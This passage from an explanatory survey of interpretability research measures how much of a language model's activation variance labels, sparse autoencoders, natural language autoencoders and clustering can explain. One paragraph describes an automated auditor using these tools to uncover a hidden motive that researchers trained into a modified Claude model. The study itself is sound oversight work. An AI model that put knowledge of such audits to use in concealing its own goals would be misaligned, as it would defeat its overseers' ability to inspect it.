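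Abrahao proves a version of this for a category of two tokens, a and b. The model's final step compares the activation with an output vector for each token, so its choice between a and b depends only on how far the activation lies along the difference between the two vectors. If all activations in the category were identical, the model would give the same odds every time, whatever the context. To change the probability of a by some amount δ, the log-odds must change by at least 4δ, because the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4. If the difference between the output vectors has length at most R, the activation must move by at least 4δ/R. Squaring this, and using a standard inequality between information and variance, gives

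D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

where D is the average squared distance of the category's activations from their mean, q̄ is the average probability of a, and I is the information that context gives the model about which of the two tokens to choose. When context matters to the choice, D cannot be zero.

The proven lower bound is loose. Abrahao measured the variance of the log-odds in 286 pairs of tokens, and it was typically 21 times the minimum. For larger categories the result is a conjecture, and he expects the constant to be at least ten thousand times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens.

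For each category, Abrahao estimated how much information context gives the model about which member comes next, and how far apart the members' mean activations lie. The stronger evidence is that the two were positively correlated in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of sorting tokens, with rank correlations of 0.58–0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. The correlation held when he replaced the model's own probabilities with counts from the corpus, and when he sorted tokens into 25 semantic classes from WordNet, a dictionary database. With parts of speech as categories, the information estimated from one model also predicted the spread in another, so the correlation does not merely reflect one model's geometry.

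However, this correlation concerns the spread between tokens within a category, which is only 4–13% of the variance. The spread among activations before the same token, which is 79–91%, showed no consistent relationship with the information measure. Abrahao explains this by proposing that the larger part also holds context the model needs for the rest of its predictions. This is plausible and fits his finding that choosing a token within its category makes up 59–64% of the model's prediction loss when there are ten categories. But he did not change the activations to test whether predictions got worse, so his results support a storage role for the smaller part much better than for the larger one.

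### The category share during training

The Pythia release includes copies of each model saved at many points in training, so Abrahao could follow the same labels as training progressed. He defined the ten categories from the final model and applied them to every earlier copy.

The category share stays at about 3% through step 16, rises severalfold between steps 32 and 64, and peaks at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. It falls to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000, as the share for context grows again. In four of the six model sizes, it then rises again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-160M, it goes from 6.5% to 11.4% by the end of training. The share recovers only slightly in the largest model. In Pythia-1B it keeps falling, and Abrahao does not know why. He left out a seventh size, Pythia-2.8B, because his software had loaded the final model in place of all eight earlier copies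 without warning.

Abrahao set four criteria for OLMo-2, an open model from a different developer, before looking at the trained copies. The category share was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after about one billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. Three of the four criteria were met. The fourth, on a separate measure of collapse, was not met because the measure followed the expected curve but rose too little at the end.

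The categories come from the final model, so they might fit earlier copies badly and understate the structure in them. Parts of speech do not have this problem, and their share of the variance in OLMo-2 followed the same path, falling from a peak of 12.8% to 5.0% and then rising to 8.4%. The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the category share was falling, so a low share does not necessarily mean that a model has learned little.

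### The Jacobian lens

The labels in Gurnee and colleagues' study come from the model's vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies the words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later in the text.

Suppose someone changes one activation slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of a final activation changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and averaged over passages and positions:

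J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages, all t, and all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation at layer ℓ by J_ℓ gives a rough prediction of its effect on the final layer. The model's matrix W_U converts final-layer activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying W_U after J_ℓ, with the model's usual rescaling in between, gives a ranked list of tokens for any activation. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a direction in layer ℓ's activation space and corresponds to one token.

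The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the activation's effect in a single passage. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, as if every layer represented words the same way the final layer does. The logit lens works well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, includes a small example on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layers 22 to 24 of 34, the lens's top word was "spiders", which does not appear in the prompt. At layer 25, the list shifted toward body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

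### From word directions to a variance share

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the word directions can usually reconstruct any activation perfectly if there is no limit on how many are used. The variance share would then be a meaningless 100%. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by summing at most k word directions with no negative strengths, and they usually set k no higher than 25. To split an activation, a greedy algorithm picks a few word directions that together approximate it well. Their sum is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

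Gurnee and colleagues chose a limit of 25 word directions by comparing them with random ones. As the algorithm adds word directions, each new one improves the reconstruction by less. An activation's occupancy is the number of word directions added before the next one would help less than a random direction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers and then levels off at about 25. They still call the limit somewhat arbitrary, and they use 16 in some experiments.

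At the median occupancy, the word directions explained at most 10% more of the activation variance than a random set of the same size. This result covers five layers in the middle band where the lens works, about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to read what is there.

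*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as less than 10% of the variance in any layer. But that figure is the excess over a set of random directions, so the full share is higher.

The difference could be substantial, because the best few of a very large number of directions will fit part of any vector by chance. Suppose the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the activations had 4,096 entries. If the word directions were random, the best 25 would still explain about 8% of the squared length of any activation. In a model twice as wide, they would explain about 4%.

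Gurnee and colleagues also computed vectors for particular concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. With k = 16, a median of 6–7% of the variance of such a vector lay in the J-space, so the J-space component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

This figure is a plain share, with no random baseline subtracted. With the vocabulary and width supposed above, the best 16 random directions would reach 5–6%. The true baseline depends on the model's width and may well be lower, but 6–7% is not clearly more than chance would produce. The evidence that this component is special therefore has to come from interventions. Swapping it changed the model's report far more often than swapping the rest of the vector did. According to Hugging Face, the share was around 10–15% for vectors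 that represented an intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

An occupancy of 25 directions may amount to only a few ideas with many near-synonyms. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that redundancy inflates the number, since several tokens can describe one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports this. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all the layers in the middle band, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, it showed nearly the whole family after a few items, including animals that had not yet appeared in the list.

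Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The Gemma example from Hugging Face tests the word lists, not the variance share.

### Names for what lies outside the word directions

Most of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues provide good evidence that people can interpret some of it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and checked which units had directions that gave sharp readings with the lens. At most about 15% of the units passed, not counting those that simply predict the next token. The units that failed included ones for the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. People can describe each of these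 clearly, but a model has little need to mention them while writing.

Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences still raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The model represented tense in a part of the activation that the word directions do not cover, and a simple probe could find it there.

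The lens also misses concepts whose names are longer than one token. It has one direction per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black" and "prompt injection" only as two separate words. To cover such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then derived a direction for each word from the activations at the end of its passages. These directions read out multi-token words about as well as single-token ones.

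They then trained a second model to propose short phrases for an activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, directions for these phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance in the assistant's replies. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. A direction that held half the original variance then counts no more than one that held a thousandth of it. The 31% therefore can't be compared with the 10% to conclude that phrases triple the coverage. The result still shows that the amount of variance with a readable description depends heavily on which descriptions are allowed.

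The J-space share can also overstate how much people understand. Every word direction has a token attached, so the method counts its variance as labelled even when the label makes no sense. Gurnee and colleagues found that the top words in the middle layers were usually relevant to the model's task. At some positions, however, they could not interpret the words, and they did not measure how often this happens.

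The shares from the two studies also cannot be added together, because the two sets of labels would overlap if applied to the same activations. Abrahao's labels come from the text and Gurnee and colleagues' come from the model, but a direction for saying "tea" tends to be active when "tea" comes next in the text. A combined figure would require applying both sets of labels to one model at one layer and counting the shared variance once.

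## Measurements by reconstruction

Labels fixed in advance leave most of the variance in a language model's activations unexplained. Sparse autoencoders often explain 65–90% of the total variance, but the task is easier because an autoencoder only has to reconstruct each activation, and nobody has to say what any part of it represents.

A reconstruction method converts an activation x into a code and converts the code back into an approximation x̂. Longer codes generally explain more of the variance, regardless of what they represent. Identifying one of 1,000 clusters takes about 10 bits, while identifying which 64 of an autoencoder's 65,536 units are active takes about 728 bits, plus more for their strengths. For an isotropic Gaussian in 512 dimensions, rate-distortion theory limits the share of variance explained to 2.7% with 10 bits and 86% with 728 bits. A real autoencoder would probably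 fall short of that limit, but much of its advantage over clustering could still come from its longer code alone.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited units, with one active per token. It could fill the activation space with directions and reconstruct every activation perfectly, giving a variance share of 100%. The paper calls this solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Naming its units would require a separate description for every tiny region of the space.

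### Sparsity against error

When a sparse autoencoder has a penalty on its strengths, training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The f's are the strengths of the units, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on them. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

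The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation contains a single feature at strength s, and the autoencoder has exactly the right direction for it. If the autoencoder assigns the feature strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. The estimate is therefore too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets f = 0. Raising λ leaves fewer units active and increases the error.

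Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest few strengths on each token, so the researcher sets the number of active units directly. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, penalize the number of active units instead of their strengths. With either method, allowing more active units reduces the error, and reconstruction becomes trivial as their number approaches the number of entries in the activation. A variance share therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of active units. Gao and colleagues also found that units became harder to describe by simple patterns of tokens when more were active at once.

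The size of the dictionary can also overstate how many units are in use, because many units in a large autoencoder stop responding to any input during training. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of units before they took countermeasures, and to 7% in their largest autoencoder afterwards.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

That largest autoencoder had 16 million units. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained it on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They trained many smaller ones as well and fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of units n and the number of active units m:

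L = 0.607 · m^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln m) + 0.267 · m^−0.085

They scaled each activation to length one and divided the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean, so L is the unexplained fraction of the scaled activations. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all, and is therefore the error that would remain however many units one added. Putting numbers into the formula gives these unexplained fractions:

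| Active units | 131,072 units | 16 million units | No limit on units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

With 32 active units, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11%, so halving that term requires a dictionary about 70 times as large. Quadrupling the number of active units reduces the irreducible term by only about a tenth.

Gao and colleagues had no clear reason to expect an irreducible term, but the formula fitted substantially better with one. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly learn to rebuild. But the last column of the table is an extrapolation, and a first term that fell more slowly at very large sizes could look much the same over the range they tested.

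### Shares reported from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, in the same year. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the middle layer. Each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active units per token. They give the same lower bound for all three, so it doesn't show how much the extra units helped. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the units were dead. They wanted units that people can interpret, and treated the training loss as only a proxy for that.

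Later figures vary widely from model to model. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder per model on all layers at once, with 32 active units per activation. These autoencoders left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Training one autoencoder for all layers is a different task from training one for each layer, although they found comparable errors for the two.

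The share of variance left unexplained can depend as much on the layer as on the model. On the study's task prompts, the autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Averaging over layers would hide this difference.

Delisle and Tan found that one direction can hold nearly all the variance in some models, and they correct for this by measuring error as a share of the variance outside that direction. Their autoencoders rebuilt the dominant direction almost exactly, so nearly all the error lay outside it. If the dominant direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an unexplained 0.03% of the total is 30% of the remaining variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correction multiplies the error by about 890. Across the models they tested, autoencoders with 64 active units left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction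 unexplained. This is less than principal component analysis left with 64 components, but it is still substantial for recent autoencoders.

We can't rank these results fairly because they come from different models, layers and numbers of active units. Shi and colleagues also warn that published figures for the remainder measure several different quantities. Low unexplained shares, such as the 6% at layer 0 and the 8% for a small Pythia model, are a poor guide to what an autoencoder could achieve at a middle layer of a large commercial model.

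### Predicting the remainder from the activation

If the remainder were pure noise, nothing about it would be predictable. Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tested whether it is predictable in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from varied text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because those are easier for autoencoders to reconstruct. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

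One regression predicts the whole remainder e from the activation x, as e ≈ Bx, where B is a matrix. It explained about half of the remainder's variance, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Another regression predicts only the remainder's squared length, a single number per token. Its reported accuracy is over 90%, with a range of 70–95% across autoencoders. The activation is therefore a very good guide to how badly the autoencoder will do on a token, but this does not mean that 90% of the missing content is predictable.

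Some predictability in the remainder is unavoidable, because an autoencoder that rebuilt nothing would leave the whole activation as its remainder, and a linear function of the activation predicts that perfectly. As expected, the regression explained less of the remainder for wider autoencoders and for those with more active units. Shrinkage alone does not explain the predictability. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but a prediction that only corrected for this would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

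Features that the dictionary has not learned would produce this result. Suppose a rare feature's direction is perpendicular to those of all other features, and the autoencoder has no unit for that feature. The reconstruction omits the feature, but projecting the activation onto its direction recovers it exactly. A linear regression can combine thousands of such projections because it has no limit on how many it uses at once.

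Engels, Smith and Tegmark then compared autoencoders of different sizes at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a smaller autoencoder's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger one's error well, although less well as the difference in size grew. The larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly, but with somewhat less error.

The non-linear part is what remains after combining the autoencoder's reconstruction with the regression's prediction. When the dictionary grew but the number of active units was held fixed, this part stayed about the same size at the middle layers that Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied most closely. It fell somewhat at other layers. They infer that extra units mainly reduce the linear part, and that making autoencoders bigger may never remove the non-linear part.

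They also tested whether the two parts differ in kind. They chose an autoencoder whose linear and non-linear remainders were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. A language model's descriptions of the units were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. These differences support the idea that the non-linear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they are small. The autoencoder still reconstructed about 40% of the non-linear part, and many of its units had usable descriptions.

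### Missing features, dense structure and errors of the method

Engels, Smith and Tegmark write the remainder as a sum of three things:

remainder = features not yet learned + dense structure + error introduced by the autoencoder

Dense structure means anything that a few directions cannot express, such as noise or a pattern spread over many dimensions. If rare features made up all the variance left after reconstruction, bigger dictionaries would eventually capture it, and auditors would mainly need more computing power. Dense structure would require a different kind of decomposition. Error from the method would be evidence only about the autoencoder, not the language model.

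They suspect that the linear part mostly consists of unlearned features and dense structure, and that the autoencoder introduces most of the non-linear part. To test this on data with a known answer, they took an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of a few known directions, and fed them back into the autoencoder. They added noise to the inputs to imitate dense structure, and to the outputs to imitate error from the autoencoder. Their estimates of the two correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the approach failed on sums of randomly chosen directions, even without noise. It therefore works on data that resemble an autoencoder's own output, and real activations may not resemble that output in the ways that matter.

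Rare features are surely part of the explanation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite Anthropic's finding that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurred predicted whether the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders had learned it. The linear remainder also shrinks as dictionaries grow. Neither finding explains why the non-linear part hardly changes.

Curved structure makes a sparse dictionary inefficient, but adding units still brings the error down toward zero. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a position on a circle. With 12 units spaced evenly around the circle and one active at a time, every position is within 15° of a unit, and the error is at most 6.7% of the squared length. With 24 units, it is at most 1.7%. Shi and colleagues make the general point that curvature alone does not establish an irreducible error.

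In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of curvature on reconstruction error, using all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of the 68 layers, they measured how fast the error fell as dictionary size grew. They also estimated the curvature of the set of activations and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the set. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in that rate of decrease.

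Curvature also changes steadily with depth, so it might only be a proxy for something else that does. Zaher and colleagues tested this by predicting held-out blocks of neighbouring layers, and the geometric measures did better than any smooth function of depth. They then made 150 artificial data sets in 128 dimensions, varying curvature and intrinsic dimension separately. Once the intrinsic dimension was at least seven, it mainly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size. Flat data sets were easy to reconstruct almost perfectly, as expected, because they had at most 16 intrinsic dimensions and the autoencoders had 32 active units.

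The study makes a good case that geometry affects how hard a layer is to reconstruct, but it does not show that any of the error is irreducible. Most layers have autoencoders of only two sizes in common, too few to tell whether the error keeps falling slowly with size or levels off. At the six layers with enough sizes, the fitted lower limits on error were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, which Zaher and colleagues call suggestive. The larger autoencoders also had different amounts of training, and the errors are fractions of squared length, not of variance.

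Errors caused by the method are the easiest to demonstrate, because researchers can change the method and see whether the error shrinks. Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept a dictionary fixed and replaced the autoencoder's quick choice of units with a careful search for each activation. This cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the non-linear part almost unchanged. Delisle and Tan's "bypass" modification cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in their other models. Better dictionaries might remove more of the error than better choices among existing units.

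Each explanation probably accounts for some of the missing variance, but nobody has established how much. None of them implies that this variance is meaningless to people. The time of day, for example, is easy to understand even if a sparse dictionary represents it badly.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder's units still need names after training. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders try to avoid this step by using text as the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study and train them together:

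1. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: training makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to a small error.

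Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation from the middle of a model in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these lists paired with activations, and the two then recovered 30–40% of the variance. Opus wrote the lists from the text alone, so this first portion reflects informed guesses about what a model would represent.

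Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 60–80%. The main examples were Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the share rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a description can help without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the preparatory stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the share of variance explained went up. Copying out the whole input would explain 100% of the variance, because running the model on the same text produces the same activation, but it would tell the reader nothing about what the model represents. The length limit prevents the verbaliser from copying long passages in full, though it does sometimes quote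 from them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which should preserve their meaning. The variance share dropped only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the share much more, but these changes also remove information.

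A meaningful description can still be wrong. When the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and check the descriptions' claims about the input text, many were false. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the verbaliser's description included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training while the variance share rose, so better reconstruction did not make individual claims more accurate.

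Deleting claims one at a time shows why false ones survive. On average, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the passage increased it more than removing an unrelated false one. A claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty, for example, probably helps the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original. The averages were noisy, and they give little help in deciding whether a particular claim is true.

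The checks also cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to verify and more interesting to auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one by editing a description. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the references from a rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. The description had therefore captured something about the model's plan. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

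The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may also add its own inferences. It could write a plausible paragraph about kings and arrests from an activation that represents little more than "Korean court history", and a reader could not tell which details came from the activation. A sparse autoencoder's units leave much less room for such invention because each one responds to a fixed direction.

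The 60–80% figure is the share of variance that the reconstructor recovers from the text, including false text, so it is not the share that people can now read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not separate the variance recovered from true claims from that recovered from false ones. Deleting claims one at a time cannot separate them either, since several claims may carry the same information.

### Comparing the two kinds of autoencoder

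Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculated the variance share from the ratio of sums, on activations scaled to length one. Gao and colleagues used the same scaling and baseline for GPT-4, and their formula gives 70–77% of variance explained for 16 million units with 32 to 128 active. The ranges overlap, but the language models, layers and texts differ, so the overlap does not show that the methods perform equally well. Templeton and colleagues' figure of at least 65% is harder to compare, because they multiplied all activations by a single constant, which leaves longer activations with more influence on the total.

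A fair comparison would train a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer of one model and report the share of variance each captures on the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both on one layer of a modified Haiku 3.5, but they tested whether each helped an automated auditor discover a motive that researchers had trained into the model. The natural language autoencoder helped, even when the auditor had no access to the training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. This advantage need not come from capturing more variance. The natural language autoencoder's verbaliser began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents that had taught the model its motive, while the sparse autoencoder had trained only on activations from general text.

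## People and models labelling the clusters

Researchers can also cluster activations first and then ask people, or another language model, to name each cluster. This measures the share of clusters that can be named, which can differ widely from the share of variance those clusters explain. Labellers might name 87 of 100 clusters that together explain little of the variance, because the members of a cluster can lie far from its centroid.

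### From a small network to BERT

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman clustered the internal states of a small network that read two- or three-word sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. Nouns and verbs formed separate clusters. The verbs then divided by whether they required a direct object, allowed one or never took one, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate. Elman had not given the network any of these categories. Words of the same kind tend to be followed by similar words, so representing them with similar states helps the network predict what comes next.

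Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the idea to BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the model. After removing function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, they kept about 210,000 word occurrences, roughly 4% of the total, so their results leave out much of ordinary text. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that add least to the within-group variance when combined. They stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial and error.

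Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences containing their words. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels, either new or from the list built up so far. They also judged whether the cluster would form a meaningful group with its closest relative in the hierarchy. Annotators could answer that they didn't know, and a final round resolved disagreements.

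The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful (87%), and 142 of 187 merged pairs (76%). Their agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful was 0.61 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If each annotator had called 87% of the clusters meaningful, any two would have agreed by chance on about 78% of them, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed on about 91%.

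The standard for a meaningful cluster was generous, since any shared linguistic property counted, from a suffix to a topic. All 279 groups the annotators saw were real clusters, so we can't tell how often they would have found a meaning in random groups of words.

### Clusters that match no known category

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with ready-made categories. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of the word occurrences in the cluster belonged to that category. Some clusters matched categories of several kinds, so the rows below overlap.

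| Categories | Share of clusters that matched one |
|---|---|
| Nine broad parts of speech | 50% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 30% |
| Capitalisation | 23% |
| Semantic tags | 10% |
| Phrase types, such as the start of a noun phrase | 6% |
| WordNet categories | 4% |

Merging the detailed parts of speech into nine broad ones raised the share of matched clusters from 30% to 50%, but the broad labels are less informative. The detailed scheme has 48 tags for 297 matched clusters, an average of at least six clusters per tag. The broad scheme has nine tags for about 500 matched clusters, an average of at least 55, so a label such as "noun" cannot distinguish one of these clusters from dozens of others.

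The annotators' labels were much finer, with 174 different labels for the 279 clusters. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers in percentages and another contained decimal numbers in sums of money. A part-of-speech tagger labels both as "cardinal number".

Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of cluster that matched no ready-made category:

- Mixtures of known categories. One cluster contained several forms of verbs, and another contained singular and plural nouns for food and plants.
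- Clusters with a clear description that the lists lacked, such as one made up of compound words.
- Clusters in which people could find no common property. Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may have learned a relation between the words that people cannot grasp.

Most of the unmatched clusters can probably be described. If 87% of all clusters are meaningful and only 50% match a broad part of speech, then at least 37% are meaningful and match none. A researcher using only the list of nine categories would count these as unlabelled, although three people who read the sentences could name them.

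### Other models and Llama 2

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to every layer of seven models, using the same 90% rule. The share of clusters that matched a known category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and was 47.2% in the version of BERT that Dalvi and colleagues had used.

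Multilingual models such as XLM-RoBERTa split words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters, especially in the early layers, consist of words that share a string of letters. Such a string counts as a known category even when it has no meaning, like the "ome" in "some" and "home", so XLM-RoBERTa's high figure does not mean that its clusters are unusually meaningful. The share of clusters that match a known category also does not track ability, since XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but fewer of its clusters match.

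When Sajjad and colleagues allowed combinations of up to three categories, they could describe most of the remaining clusters. One cluster mixed the names of countries with the adjectives derived from them. Combinations make it easier for a cluster to match by accident, so such a match is weaker evidence than a match with a single category. Some clusters had a further property that no combination described, such as similarity in meaning among the verb forms in a cluster.

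Hierarchical clustering of 200,000 activations takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, which limited these studies to small samples. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) used k-means instead, and could cluster more than 900,000 activations in about 14 gigabytes. This let them apply the approach to Llama 2, Meta's open seven-billion-parameter model.

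Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same part of speech, and coverage is the share of parts of speech that have at least one such cluster. At layer 20 of Llama 2, alignment was 27.5% and coverage was 55.6%. Removing rare and very common words, as the earlier studies had done, lowered alignment to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%. Filtering words this way can therefore nearly halve the number of categories a researcher finds in the same layer.

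The 27.5% is close to the 30% for BERT, but the two studies used different thresholds, numbers of clusters and texts. Hawasly and colleagues compared Llama 2's clusters only with parts of speech, so their study does not show how many of the other 72.5% a person could name.

### Clusters and decoys in Qwen

In 2026, a researcher clustered activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and had another language model judge the result. The text was 50,000 documents from the Pile, each cut to 512 tokens, which gave nearly 25 million activations from the residual stream at layer 20. The researcher subtracted the mean, scaled every activation to length one and ran k-means on a random million of them to get 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two then produced 2,048.

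Many of the first 64 clusters had obvious descriptions, such as adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. One cluster of nouns divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Several of the smallest clusters contained only the word "in", but in different settings: after a verb, in medical text, or at the start of a sentence. Other splits made no sense. For example, the cluster of verbs split into two halves that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be".

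To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researcher took the 20 tokens closest to each cluster's centroid, each with up to 25 tokens of text on either side. The researcher showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash these 20 snippets next to 20 decoys, each from a different cluster, and asked it to pick the set that came from a single cluster. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the same test on the units of a sparse autoencoder, it was right about 79% of the time.

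The comparison favours the clusters, as the researcher acknowledged. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 units and a smaller sample of text, which left about 39 candidates per unit, so the top 20 were about half of all the times the unit was active. These included many weak activations, which are often harder to describe. A fair test would draw snippets from the same part of the range for both methods, for example by choosing members at random.

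Even the 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge only had to detect that one set of snippets had something in common, such as a repeated word, and did not have to write a label. Tokens close to any point in activation space are likely to be similar, even if the point lies in the middle of a smooth cloud with no clusters. The result shows that nearby activations come from similar text, but not that the boundaries between the clusters are real. The researcher also inserted centroids into the model and reported two cases in which the model's output changed to fit the cluster.

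### Clusters of susceptibilities

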